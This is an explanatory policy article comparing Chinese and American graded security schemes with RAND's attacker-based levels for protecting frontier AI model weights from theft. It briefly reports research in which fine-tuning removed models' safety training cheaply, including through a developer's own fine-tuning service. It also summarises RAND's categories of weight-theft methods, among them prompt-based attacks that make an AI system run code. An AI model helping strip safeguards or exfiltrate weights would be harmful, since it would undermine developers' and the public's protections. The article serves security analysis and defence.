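# Graded protection levels for securing frontier AI model weights

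## What graded protection is and why it is proposed for AI models

Graded protection is a way of regulating information security in which a government or an industry sorts computer systems into levels, usually by how much harm a breach would cause, and requires owners of higher-level systems to do more to protect them. China has one national scheme, the Multi-Level Protection Scheme (MLPS). The United States has several, of which the best known are FISMA for federal agencies, FedRAMP for cloud services and CMMC for defence contractors. Since 2023, researchers, AI companies and legislators have proposed similar rules for the most capable AI models, mainly to prevent theft of the models' weights.

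### Model weights

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Training passes enormous amounts of text and other data through a network of simple calculations and gradually adjusts the weights until the network makes fewer errors. Each weight sets how much influence one piece of data has on the next step of the calculation, as Nee explains in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. The file contains the model's abilities, so anyone who copies it can run the model without the owner's involvement.

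The file is large and expensive to make. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) draws on interviews with 32 specialists, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies (those that train models at or near the most capable in existence). It puts the weights of leading models in the terabytes and cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a finished model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. At half a cent per thousand tokens, and about three words to four tokens, the money that trained GPT-4 would have paid for nearly 12 trillion words of output. These figures are old, and spending has since grown a great deal. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, reserves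 its top class of developer for companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years.

A thief avoids that expense. According to RAND, the thief still needs computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the layout of the network that developers fix before training. An attacker might infer the architecture from the weights. Computing power is a hurdle because holding a model of several terabytes in memory takes many specialised chips, but a state or a well-funded criminal group can buy or rent them.

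Most people reach a frontier model through its developer's servers, where the developer can log requests, block answers and suspend accounts. A thief running a stolen copy on their own machines avoids all of these controls, and the safeguards trained into the model give little protection either. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points to research in which a small number of extra training examples removed such safeguards and left the model's abilities intact. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites work by Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Llama 2 was well behind the frontier even when it came out in 2023, and doing the same to a current frontier model would cost more, though probably still a tiny fraction of the training bill. Safeguards can also be removed without stealing the model. The same paper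 cites Zhan and colleagues, who stripped protections from a closed model through its developer's own fine-tuning service. A developer can stop that kind of abuse by shutting down the service, but it has no way to recall a stolen copy.

The techniques used to train a model are also worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023 better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. But techniques fit in an email or an engineer's memory, and dozens of people need to know them. Weights are easier to protect because the files are large. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to leave a building over a one-gigabit connection, and three months if engineers cap the connection at one megabit per second. Few employees need to read the whole file, so a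 developer can keep all its copies on a small number of guarded machines. Weights are therefore the most practical thing to protect, along with the training infrastructure, which includes the data centres, networks, software and staff access that a company uses to train and run its models.

Not everyone agrees that all weights need guarding. Meta, Nvidia and the model-sharing company Hugging Face favour publishing them, and in 2024 the US telecommunications agency NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions on open weights. RAND's report leaves the question open. It excludes models whose weights nobody considers critical, and notes that guarding particular copies is pointless once a developer has published a model.

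That dispute is much of the reason for proposing levels instead of one rule. Strict protection is slow to build and awkward to work under. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take five years to develop. Requiring that much protection for every model would stop ordinary work, but a rule that every developer could meet today would leave the most dangerous models exposed. With levels, a regulator can require the hardest measures only for models whose theft would do serious damage, though it must then specify which models those are.

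### The parts of a graded scheme

Someone has to decide which level a system belongs to, which most schemes call classification and the Chinese scheme calls grading. Each level has a baseline, which is a list of required security measures such as two-step login or a locked server room. These measures are called controls. An assessor checks the system against the baseline. An authority then records the result or gives permission to operate, and an owner whose system does not meet the baseline faces some penalty.

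China's Ministry of Public Security, the national police authority, described its version of this sequence in a circular available in English as DigiChina's *Guiding Opinions on Implementing the Cybersecurity Multi-Level Protection System* (2020). Suppose a city hospital is planning a new network for patient records. During planning, the hospital proposes one of the five levels based on what the network will do, whom it will serve and what data it will handle. If the proposed level is 2 or higher, the hospital files the proposal with the police, who check the reasoning and issue a certificate if they agree. If the network is Level 3, the hospital builds it to the national standard for that level and must hire an approved assessment body to test it before it is switched on and every year afterward. The hospital sends each report to the police and must correct the faults the assessors find.

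American federal agencies go through similar steps in a different order. An agency classifies its system, selects and installs the controls, and has an assessor test them. A named senior official then signs an authorisation to operate, and by signing accepts the remaining risk. The Chinese certificate, by contrast, is issued before the test and confirms the system's level.

Each step also gives somebody a reason to cut corners. Owners who choose their own level can save money by choosing a low one, which is why the Chinese police review the choice. An assessor paid by the owner may not want to lose a client. A penalty works only if it costs more than the protection would have. Even when everyone behaves well, a baseline lists defences without specifying which attackers they must stop. A system that passes had the listed controls in place when the assessor looked, but those controls might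 still not stop a determined foreign intelligence service, which may be the main concern for frontier AI.

### The Chinese and American schemes

China's State Council called for computer information systems to be protected by security level in its 1994 regulations and left the Ministry of Public Security to work out the details. In 2007 the ministry and three other agencies issued full working rules, now known as MLPS 1.0, with five levels based on how much an attack that damaged a system would harm national security, social order and economic interests. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, gave the scheme a basis in statute and extended it to all "network operators". That term covers every entity that uses a network to operate or provide services, according to Inside Privacy, the blog of the law firm Covington. In May 2019 the market regulator published three national standards,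 for the baselines, for security design and for assessment. They took effect that December as MLPS 2.0 and extended the scheme to cloud platforms, mobile applications, connected devices and industrial control systems. When legislators revised the law in October 2025, the scheme's legal basis moved from Article 21 to Article 23, according to Tencent Cloud's *Multi-Level Protection Scheme* (2025).

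The American schemes developed one at a time, for different kinds of owner, around a shared catalogue of controls. The Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA), which Congress passed in 2002 and updated in 2014, requires federal agencies to protect their information systems in proportion to the harm a compromise would do. Under the method set by NIST, the federal standards body, an agency rates each system Low, Moderate or High impact and applies the matching baseline from the catalogue, NIST SP 800-53, first published in 2005. When agencies began to rent commercial cloud services, each had to vet the same suppliers, so the White House budget office created FedRAMP in December 2011 to let one security assessment of a cloud service serve many agencies. Congress wrote the programme into statute in December 2022. From the end of 2017, the Defense Department required contractors that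 handled its sensitive but unclassified information to apply a set of NIST controls, but it mostly relied on the firms' own statements that they had done so. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), first published in January 2020 with five levels and cut to three in 2021, adds outside assessment for much of that work. The department began writing CMMC into contracts in November 2025, with a three-year phase-in.

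### From company policies to bills in Congress

The first graded rules for AI came from the companies themselves. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December. Both match dangerous model abilities with safeguards that the company promises to have in place. RAND's 2024 study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, then offered common terms for security. It defined five levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should stop, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of leading states, but did not assign models to levels. Some companies borrowed from it directly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one framework that names the RAND study as the basis for its security measures. The company promised to apply those measures once its models proved proficient at certain threats. The evaluation gave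 the company zero for measurable security thresholds because it had offered none. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks during 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and most of what the frameworks contain remains voluntary.

Legislators have since begun to write weight security into law. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to protect them against theft, and the accompanying Code of Practice also covers this duty (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). In the United States, California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks that cover the security of weights, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Illinois followed with an act that its governor signed in July 2026 and that takes effect in January 2027. The FRONTIER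 Act would impose similar duties nationwide and add yearly independent audits. But binding federal rules have moved slowly. In September 2026, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and company heads signed a voluntary accord at the White House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

Little of this is graded protection in the Chinese or American sense. These laws require developers to secure their weights and, in most cases, to publish how, but they do not define levels with a baseline for each. The FRONTIER Act does have tiers, but they sort companies by revenue and spending, so a small firm with a very dangerous model would have lighter duties than a very large firm with a harmless one.

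A fuller version appears in *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal. Federal agencies would have six months to publish a scale of AI hazard levels and the safeguards each requires, modeled on the government's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and its biosafety levels for laboratories. Federal examiners would work inside the companies and test, among other things, whether the safeguards protect a model from theft. Senator Maria Cantwell's October 2026 outline is similar but less detailed. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), NIST would write standards with "proportionate safeguards" and developers would need an independent audit before release.

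### How far the comparison holds

The oldest of these AI policies is about three years old, and the laws are younger. Chinese and American officials have run graded schemes for much longer and have had time to learn how owners behave when they pick their own level, what assessment costs a small firm, and how often attackers get into systems that passed. China took thirteen years to get from a principle to full working rules, and the Pentagon took nearly six to get CMMC from a published framework into contracts, whereas frontier developers replace their best models within months.

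The resemblance has limits, most obviously in scale. MLPS applies to nearly every organisation in China that runs a network. A scheme that large depends on standard checklists and many assessors to work through them, because nobody could study each system individually. Only a handful of companies hold frontier weights. A government could assign each one a team of resident examiners, so the failings of the national schemes that come from volume need not recur.

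The attackers differ as well, because frontier weights might well be a foreign intelligence service's top priority, while most systems in the national schemes hold nothing that would be. If ordinary criminals regularly get past a baseline, it will not protect weights from a state, but a good record against criminals is little evidence of how it would fare against a state.

A national scheme can succeed by reducing breaches across many thousands of systems, but a single theft of model weights can be enough to defeat the purpose of protecting them. Suppose five companies hold models of similar ability and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of losing its weights in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is about 23 per cent. If four of the companies cut their risk to 1 per cent and the fifth does nothing, the chance falls to about 9 per cent, and the fifth company accounts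 for more than half of it. An average level of compliance that would be respectable across a civil service could leave most of the danger in place among these companies.

The government systems most like those holding frontier weights are probably the ones that hold state secrets, which the United States and China both treat separately. FISMA leaves national security systems to the defence and intelligence authorities, and China's 2007 measures put systems with state secrets under the secrecy administration. Much of the security record of these systems is secret, so the public evidence comes mainly from ordinary systems, which are the least like a frontier developer's.

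## How national schemes assign a level

In both China and the American federal government, the organisation that runs a system makes the first judgement of its level. Chinese owners judge who would suffer, and how badly, if an attacker broke into the system or it stopped working. American agencies judge how much damage would follow if outsiders read the system's information, altered it or cut off access to it. The Defense Department sorts its contractors by the kind of information they hold, without estimating the damage for each contractor's system.

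### Grading in China

The method comes from a national standard, *GB/T 22240-2020* (2020), which replaced a 2008 version and covers systems that hold no state secrets. Some industries have their own editions, which list typical systems and suggest levels for them. The national broadcasting regulator's grading guide, *广播电视网络安全等级保护定级指南* (国家广播电视总局, 2020), is a detailed example.

The owner first defines the system's boundaries. Under the broadcasting guide, a system can be graded if one organisation is clearly responsible for its security, it does a fairly self-contained job and it consists of several connected parts, so a lone server does not qualify. In a factory, the sensors and controllers count as one system, while the software that manages production is graded separately. A cloud provider grades its platform, and each customer grades the application it runs there.

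Next the owner names the interest that a breach or breakdown would harm. Owners must consider national security first, then social order and the public interest, then the lawful rights of citizens and organisations. These categories are broad. National security includes "cultural strength" as well as territorial sovereignty and social stability, and the public interest includes people's ability to use public facilities and services.

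The owner then rates the harm as ordinary, serious or especially serious. Ordinary harm means the organisation works less well but keeps its main functions going, with small losses and limited effects on society. Serious harm means a marked drop in what it can do, and higher losses. Especially serious harm means the organisation can no longer do its job or the losses are extremely high. The definitions give no figures for money lost or people affected.

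With those two answers the owner reads the level off a matrix:

| Interest harmed | Ordinary harm | Serious harm | Especially serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights of citizens and organisations | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Social order and public interest | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| National security | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |

The top row goes no higher than Level 2, no matter how many people a breach hurts or how badly. An owner can assign Level 3 only by classifying the harm as damage to public order or national security.

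The ministry's draft regulations of June 2018 were stricter. *China Publishes the Draft Regulations on the Classified Protection of Cybersecurity* (Hunton Andrews Kurth, 2018) summarises them. Article 15 put especially serious harm to citizens at Level 3, where yearly testing begins, and the 2020 guide moved it down to Level 2. China's securities industry sorts its systems into five classes of its own. Like the 2018 draft, its table, *网络和信息系统分类表*, uses the third level for especially serious harm, in this case to investors.

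The owner applies the matrix twice, once for business information (the consequences if somebody leaks, alters or destroys the data) and once for system service (the consequences if the system stops). The higher result becomes the system's level. A flood-warning service might hold no data worth stealing and still reach Level 3 because of the harm an outage could cause.

An owner can adopt a Level 1 grade itself. From Level 2 upward, it must assemble a panel of security and business experts to judge in writing whether the grade is reasonable. The grade then goes to the industry's ministry or regulator, if there is one, and finally to the police. The detailed filing rules, *信息安全等级保护备案实施细则* (2020), give the owner 30 days from settling the level to file, normally with the network security department of the city's police. The 2018 draft would have cut that to ten working days. If the police reject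 the grade, the owner has to start again. The owner must also regrade when the system's data or services change enough to alter the likely harm.

Industry guides give owners less discretion. The broadcasting regulator treats its suggested levels as minimums, with Level 4 for the system that puts a national station's programmes on air, Level 3 for a county station's, and Level 2 for most stations' email. It also sets a minimum, in principle, of Level 3 for big-data platforms that serve the public and hold large amounts of personal information. The securities table is more specific and uses thresholds based on user numbers. A broker's live trading system falls in the fourth class if it averaged more than a million active users a day over the last 20 trading days, and in the third class if it averaged more than 100,000. An outsider can check a user count much more easily than a judgment of "serious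 harm".

### The American rules

Federal agencies classify their systems under NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199, 2004). NIST decided early to sort systems by the impact of a breach, according to Nextgov's *NIST releases draft security standard* (2003).

An agency makes three ratings. Confidentiality concerns outsiders reading the information, integrity concerns somebody altering or destroying it, and availability concerns the agency or the public losing access to it. Each gets a Low rating if the loss would have a limited adverse effect on the agency's operations, its assets or individuals. The rating is Moderate for a serious effect and High for a severe or catastrophic one. NIST explains the last boundary partly in terms of injury: harm to people that involves death or life-threatening injury is High, and significant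 harm short of that is Moderate. The agency writes the result as a security category:

SC = {(confidentiality, impact), (integrity, impact), (availability, impact)}

Most systems hold several kinds of information, so the agency rates each kind and takes the highest value for each of the three objectives. One of NIST's examples is a control system for electric power at a large military installation. Its sensor readings don't have to be secret, but wrong or missing readings would be disastrous, so they rate High for integrity and availability. Its routine administrative records rate Low for all three objectives. The whole system therefore rates Low for confidentiality and High for integrity and availability.

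FIPS 200, a companion standard from 2006, then reduces the three ratings to one. The system's level is the highest of them:

system level = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)

The power system is therefore High-impact, and the agency starts from the High baseline of controls. FedRAMP uses the same ratings for cloud services.

Under CMMC, the office that buys the work, rather than the contractor, chooses the level and writes it into the contract, so a contractor cannot lower its level by playing down the harm. A contractor that holds only federal contract information, the unpublished but fairly routine details of its work for the government, needs Level 1. One that holds controlled unclassified information, such as technical drawings of a weapon part, needs Level 2. Level 3 is for a small group of contractors whose controlled information matters most. In January 2025 guidance, the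 Defense Department told programme offices to consider Level 3 for breakthrough technology, for large collections of controlled information in one place, and for systems whose compromise would create weaknesses across the department.

These Level 3 criteria fit frontier weights better than anything in the Chinese matrix or FIPS 199. Weights are an advanced technology and concentrate an enormous investment in one set of files, and the criteria replace the owner's judgement with the buyer's. But a contractor accepts the Pentagon's view because it wants the contract, and a developer that sells mostly to the public would need some other reason to accept a regulator's.

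### One police database under both schemes

Suppose a city police force runs a single database system that holds residents' identity numbers and addresses, crime reports and the names of informants. None of the data is a state secret.

Under the Chinese rules, the force first considers the harm a leak would cause. Residents would face fraud and blackmail, and informants might face violence. This is especially serious harm to citizens, which the matrix places at only Level 2. A leak covering a whole city would also disturb public order. The system is Level 3 if the force rates that harm as serious and Level 4 if especially serious. The definitions give little help in choosing between the two ratings. In the broadcasting guide, serious harm involves bad effects on society over a "fairly wide" area (较大范围) and especially serious harm involves them over a "wide" area (大范围), a difference of one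 character in Chinese.

The force would next assess an outage. If officers could not look anybody up for several days, they would do their jobs badly, which probably counts as serious harm to public order and gives Level 3 again. The likely result is therefore Level 3, with an argument for Level 4 on the information side. The force would then convene its experts and file the grade. On the plain wording of the filing rules, a city organisation files with the network security department of the city police or of a higher force, so the police force could end up filing with its own colleagues.

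FISMA does not bind American cities, but NIST invites state and local governments to use the standard. The database's confidentiality rating is High, because exposing an informant could get that person killed. Integrity is perhaps Moderate, since a false record could lead to a wrongful arrest, and availability is Moderate because officers can use radio and paper for a while. NIST gives the same three ratings in a similar example, a law enforcement body with extremely sensitive investigative information. The highest rating sets the overall category, so the database is in the top American category, while the Chinese version is at the third of five levels.

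The ratings depend on different facts. A few informants in mortal danger are enough for a High rating under FIPS 199, and the number of other residents hardly matters. The informants alone would put the database at Level 2 in the Chinese matrix, and it reaches Level 3 because the leak would affect a whole city. If the force moved the informants' files to a separate system, the American rating for the remaining records might fall to Moderate, though NIST guidance allows an agency to rate a large collection higher than its individual records. The Chinese grade would probably stay at Level 3.

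Neither method fits stolen weights neatly. FIPS 199 defines impact by the effect on the organisation and on individuals, but the theft of a dangerous model would hurt people who have no connection with the developer. Under NIST's later guidance, agencies should also consider harm to other organisations and to the nation. The Chinese matrix starts from harm to society, which suits the problem better, but somebody would still have to decide whether the theft of a particular model would cause "serious" or "especially serious" harm to national security.

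### Where grading goes wrong

In the Chinese scheme, an owner that aims for a low level can save the cost of stricter controls and also avoid outside review at Level 1, or the compulsory yearly test at Level 2. The owner also convenes the experts who review its grade.

*医疗机构信息系统等级保护定级工作指南* (2023), a guide for hospitals in Guangdong province, offers some evidence of how this can lower grades. It was produced by a provincial network security association, 广东省计算机信息网络安全协会, and its drafting organisations include about three dozen hospitals as well as security companies. The guide reproduces the national matrix, in which serious harm to citizens means Level 2. But an annex converts the matrix into scores, and any harm to citizens scores 1, even when it is especially serious. The service side gets a separate score, which for clinical systems is 3 at the largest class of hospital, 2 at the middle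 class and 1 at the smallest. The higher score sets the level.

The discrepancy makes no difference at a large hospital, because the service score raises the clinical system to Level 3 anyway. It could matter a good deal at a hospital in the smallest class. If that hospital counts a leak of its records as harm to its patients alone, it arrives at Level 1, where neither experts nor police review the grade. The national matrix would have given Level 2. The annex permits the lower grade but doesn't require it, because the hospital could also count the leak as harm to the public interest and reach Level 2. The discrepancy may be a drafting error, but it favours the organisations that the guide covers, and they helped to write the guide.

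It is hard to know how common such low grades are, since there seems to be no public count of systems that owners filed at the wrong level. For the first national grading drive, *关于开展全国重要信息系统安全等级保护定级工作的通知* (2007), issued by the police ministry (公安部) and three other agencies, gave owners in telecommunications, banking, railways, electricity and many other sectors only from July to October to grade their important systems.

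An owner can also change the assigned level by moving the system's boundary. The broadcasting regulator lets a station divide a large system into several, so that it can spend money where it matters, and merge closely related systems that have the same owner. Its table for a national station lists nine systems, one at Level 4, two at Level 3 and six at Level 2. If the station merged them all, the combined system would have to meet Level 4, because a network with several functions takes the highest suggested level among them.

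Splitting makes sense when the parts are separate. But one of the six Level 2 systems at the national station connects the other systems, and another handles their monitoring and security management. An attacker who controlled either might have a good route to the Level 4 system that puts programmes on air. The Level 4 controls may stop that attacker, but the grades do not reflect the connection. The same regulator is more careful with cloud platforms, which in principle must not be graded lower than any system running on them.

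Frontier developers keep copies of the weights in long-term storage, in the memory of the servers that answer users, and sometimes on machines that researchers use for experiments. A developer that defined its top-level system as the storage alone could comply fully and leave the other copies under weaker protection. The software that schedules jobs across the data centre holds no weights, but whoever controls it may be able to reach every machine that does. A rule like the one for cloud platforms would solve most of this by giving anything that can control the machines holding weights the same level as the weights. It would also greatly enlarge the top-level system, so developers would want to cut the number of machines with access, which is probably the most useful effect the rule could have.

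The American highest-of-three rule tends to err the other way. Of the 27 possible combinations of three ratings, one produces a Low system, seven produce Moderate and nineteen produce High. Real systems are not spread evenly across these combinations, but a single High rating is enough to apply the High baseline to the whole system. NIST defends the rule on the grounds that the three objectives depend on each other. For example, an intruder who can alter the software that controls access can soon read the files as well. That is often true, but NIST still lets agencies relax controls that serve only a lower-rated objective if a risk assessment supports the change. The rules for American national security systems drop the single rating and keep the three ratings separate, so a system can have strict secrecy controls and modest requirements for staying online.

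Theft of model weights is a failure of confidentiality, which would be rated High for a dangerous model. Losing access to one store of weights for a day would cost the company money but do little other harm. The highest-of-three rule would still require the High baseline's availability controls, which include backups and an alternate storage site. Each backup is another copy that could be stolen. A developer could encrypt the backups and guard the second site equally well, but it might have been safer not to make those copies. A scheme for weights would do better to rate confidentiality and integrity separately from availability, as the national security rules do.

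CMMC avoids most of these arguments by basing the level on the type of information, but it depends on officials labelling that information correctly. In 2023 the Defense Department's inspector general found that parts of the department had not effectively overseen whether documents and emails carried the required markings for controlled information. A contractor that receives an unmarked drawing may not know that it needs Level 2 protection. Model weights would be easier to label, since there are few frontier models and everybody involved knows which files hold them.

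### Refreshing the grades in 2025

Grades also go out of date. A system that held a few thousand records when its owner filed it may hold millions ten years later. The rules require the owner to regrade it, but nobody else may notice the change. In 2025 China's police ministry tried to correct outdated grades nationwide. It issued a letter (document 1001) on 8 March and a second (document 1846) on 27 April that answered 24 questions about the first. According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, every system at Level 2 or above had to update its filing between 8 March and 30 November.

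The ministry also required owners to complete a new survey of their data along with the updated filing, including what they held and what crossed the border. Until then, filings had mostly described systems, and a system's level gives little information about where its data goes once somebody copies it.

The letters also addressed Level 5, which the matrix reserves for especially serious harm to national security. *网络安全 2026* (2026), a yearbook from the Chinese security company NSFOCUS (绿盟科技), reports that document 1846 explained which systems belong there, what standard assessors should use and how often they should test. Level 5 status also became an important factor in identifying critical information infrastructure, a separate legal category with extra duties, though the ministry stressed that the two are not equivalent. NSFOCUS saw this as a practical improvement because the earlier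 regulations only listed sectors and let authorities designate systems within them.

A regulator of model weights could borrow both measures. The data survey is more urgent because developers copy the weights to new machines whenever demand grows, so a filing that was accurate in March could be wrong by June. The regulator would need a current register that lists every copy of the weights, the system that holds it, and that system's level.

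## Security levels defined by the attacker

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels according to which attackers a system could probably keep away from the weights, however valuable or dangerous those weights are. National schemes instead start from the damage a breach would do. RAND's researchers defined five classes of attacker, listed the ways to steal weights, estimated which classes could use each method, and used those estimates to sort defences into levels.

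### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls the classes operational capacities, numbered OC1 to OC5. Each describes an operation by the people, time and money needed to match it.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No tools or access |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure |
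| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
| OC4, standard operations of leading institutions | 100, including hackers, spies and specialists in physical break-ins | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
| OC5, top-priority operations of the top institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

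In RAND (2024), the names of the classes are examples, and an attacker's class depends on figures such as staff and budget, so a gang with an intelligence agency's staff and money would count as OC4. The classes are cumulative, so an OC4 operation can do anything an OC3 operation can.

OC3 includes well-known criminal groups and industrial spies, but also disgruntled researchers who have few hacking skills but a legitimate login. RAND grouped these dissimilar attackers because defending against either kind takes about the same investment, and SL3 combines the measures needed for both.

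The budgets cover only the operation itself. In RAND's example, an analyst prices a way of taking over the Chrome browser at $500,000. An agency that already owns one can use it again for very little, so the state classes are stronger than their budgets suggest. The budgets are still plausible. RAND estimates that the top states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. A hundred would cost at most $1 billion, which fits within the $3.7 billion or more that the Pentagon had for cyber operations in 2020. One OC5 operation could cost $1 billion over several years, and even a superpower can afford only a few.

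Each security level corresponds to one attacker class, from SL1 for OC1 to SL5 for OC5. RAND words the higher levels more cautiously. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, an SL4 system can likely stop "most" standard state operations, and an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations. A developer could therefore meet RAND's definition of SL5 and still lose its weights to a sufficiently determined state.

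### From attack methods to levels

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to steal weights. Most have a documented real-world case. RAND included others if several experts reported cases that aren't public, or if most of those who commented thought the method was new but likely. Some need very little skill, such as plugging in a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a computer.

The 32 interviewees then scored each method from 1 to 5 for how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with it. A score of 1 means that a single operation has up to a 20 per cent chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 per cent. The scores are for an attack on an average technology company with SL1 security. Success means getting closer to the weights, which may still be several steps away. Eighteen of the interviewees worked, or had worked,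 at frontier AI companies, six worked on information security for the government's national security agencies, six in the security industry and two on insider threats.

RAND showed the experts draft scores, asked for objections and held workshops where they could debate them. The final scores roughly reflect the middle of the experts' opinions, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers and most commented on fewer than half of the methods.

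Defences against an attack method start at the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on that method. In a side-channel attack, for example, a spy learns secrets from what equipment leaks as it runs, such as radio emissions. RAND scores these attacks 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3 for OC1 to OC5. OC4 is the first to score above 1, so an SL3 developer needs no side-channel defences. They start at SL4, where weight storage must resist eavesdropping and the simplest emission attacks. SL5 adds stronger countermeasures, such as deliberate noise.

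Counting the scores above 1 shows how many methods RAND considers feasible for each class:

| Category, with an example | Methods | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (exploiting a software flaw) | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Compromising credentials (tricking staff out of a password) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Undermining access control (breaking its encryption) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
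| Bypassing access control (finding a less secure copy) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| AI-specific attacks (a prompt that makes the system run code) | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Unusual access to data or networks (side channels, wiretaps) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Physical access (an armed break-in) | 7 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Supply chain (tampering with a supplier's product) | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
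| Human intelligence (bribing an employee) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| All | 38 | 10 | 15 | 29 | 37 | 38 |

The largest jump is at OC3, which gains 14 methods, including bribery and extortion. OC5 gains only one, military takeover, and no company can do much about that. (RAND counts eight methods that only OC4 and OC5 can use. The scores give nine, so RAND probably left out military takeover.)

The rule alone would thus make SL5 almost the same as SL4. The levels differ because the strongest states are better at methods that OC4 can already attempt. For instance, the score for an armed break-in rises from 2 to 4, as does the score for getting into a network with no outside connection. RAND had to judge how much extra protection this requires, and says it settled the benchmarks, its lists of measures for each level, through repeated consultation. The lists sometimes depart from the rule at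 lower levels too. Amateurs score 2 for attacks that use a prompt to run code, so the rule would put defences against these attacks at SL1, but the first measures for hardening a model against hostile inputs appear at SL2.

The cut-off is also looser than the word "infeasible" suggests. If ten crime syndicates each had a 10 per cent chance of pulling off a side-channel attack, each would score 1, and SL3 would require no defence against the attack. Yet the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 65 per cent if their attempts were independent. RAND acknowledges that repeated attempts raise the odds, but its scores are for single operations.

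### Grading by attacker compared with grading by harm

The main advantage of an attacker-based level is that someone can try to disprove a claim that a system meets it. To test a claim of SL3, a regulator could hire ten experienced professionals, give them $1 million and several months, and see whether they reach the weights. If they do, the system is not SL3. A breach would not show that a High rating under FISMA was wrong, because that rating describes how bad a breach would be.

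An OC4 test would cost up to $10 million, which is 0.1 per cent of the $10 billion in spending that puts a company in the FRONTIER Act's top class. But nobody can hire an OC5 team, because it needs a thousand specialists with knowledge the public does not have. Only a major intelligence agency could stage anything close. Hired testers also cannot actually blackmail an engineer or storm a data centre, and both methods are on RAND's list. The highest levels are therefore the hardest to test. Passing a test is also weaker evidence than failing one, because the testers may have missed something.

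Owners usually know more about the harm a breach would cause than about who might attack them. A police force that holds informants' names can predict fairly well what a leak would do, but to choose one of RAND's levels it would have to guess whether a local gang or a foreign intelligence service was interested, and how much either would spend. Grading by harm also covers accidents, such as a disk failure at a flood-warning service, whereas RAND dealt only with theft. This omission matters less for model weights, because theft is the main worry.

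RAND leaves companies and governments to decide which attackers a particular model must withstand, and they still have to consider harm when they do. It suggests they look at what the model can do, whether that threatens national security or competitiveness, and whether similar abilities are already available elsewhere.

RAND's levels also include parts of the national schemes. SL3 calls for CMMC's Level 3 measures and SL4 calls for compliance with FedRAMP High, each alongside many other requirements. RAND therefore considers the top FedRAMP baseline only part of what is needed to stop an ordinary operation by a capable state.

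### Where the experts disagreed

The security levels depend on expert guesses, which diverged most at the highest levels. The experts largely agreed about what OC1 to OC3 could do and about the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2. At SL3 they disagreed about details, such as whether to add or drop a few measures. They disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough to keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

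A rule requiring SL4 would waste a great deal of money and slow research needlessly if the optimists are right. If the pessimists are right, SL5 would create a false sense of security, and the only safe course with a sufficiently dangerous model is not to build it. Public evidence cannot show which side is right because the relevant operations are secret.

The experts also disagreed about particular measures. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have authorised access to the weights, while others called such a sharp cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. They disagreed just as strongly about capping how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Supporters thought a cap would stop theft without much disruption, while opponents thought it would hurt legitimate work without stopping anyone. The experts agreed more readily on which measures belonged on each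 list than on which contributed most to security, and this is a problem for a developer that can't adopt them all at once.

Side-channel attacks were among the most disputed methods. If the experts had scored OC3 at 2 instead of 1, the defences would have moved down to SL3, and every developer at that level would have needed them. The boundary between those scores is a 20 per cent chance of success, and it is hard to estimate the odds that precisely for an attack few people have seen.

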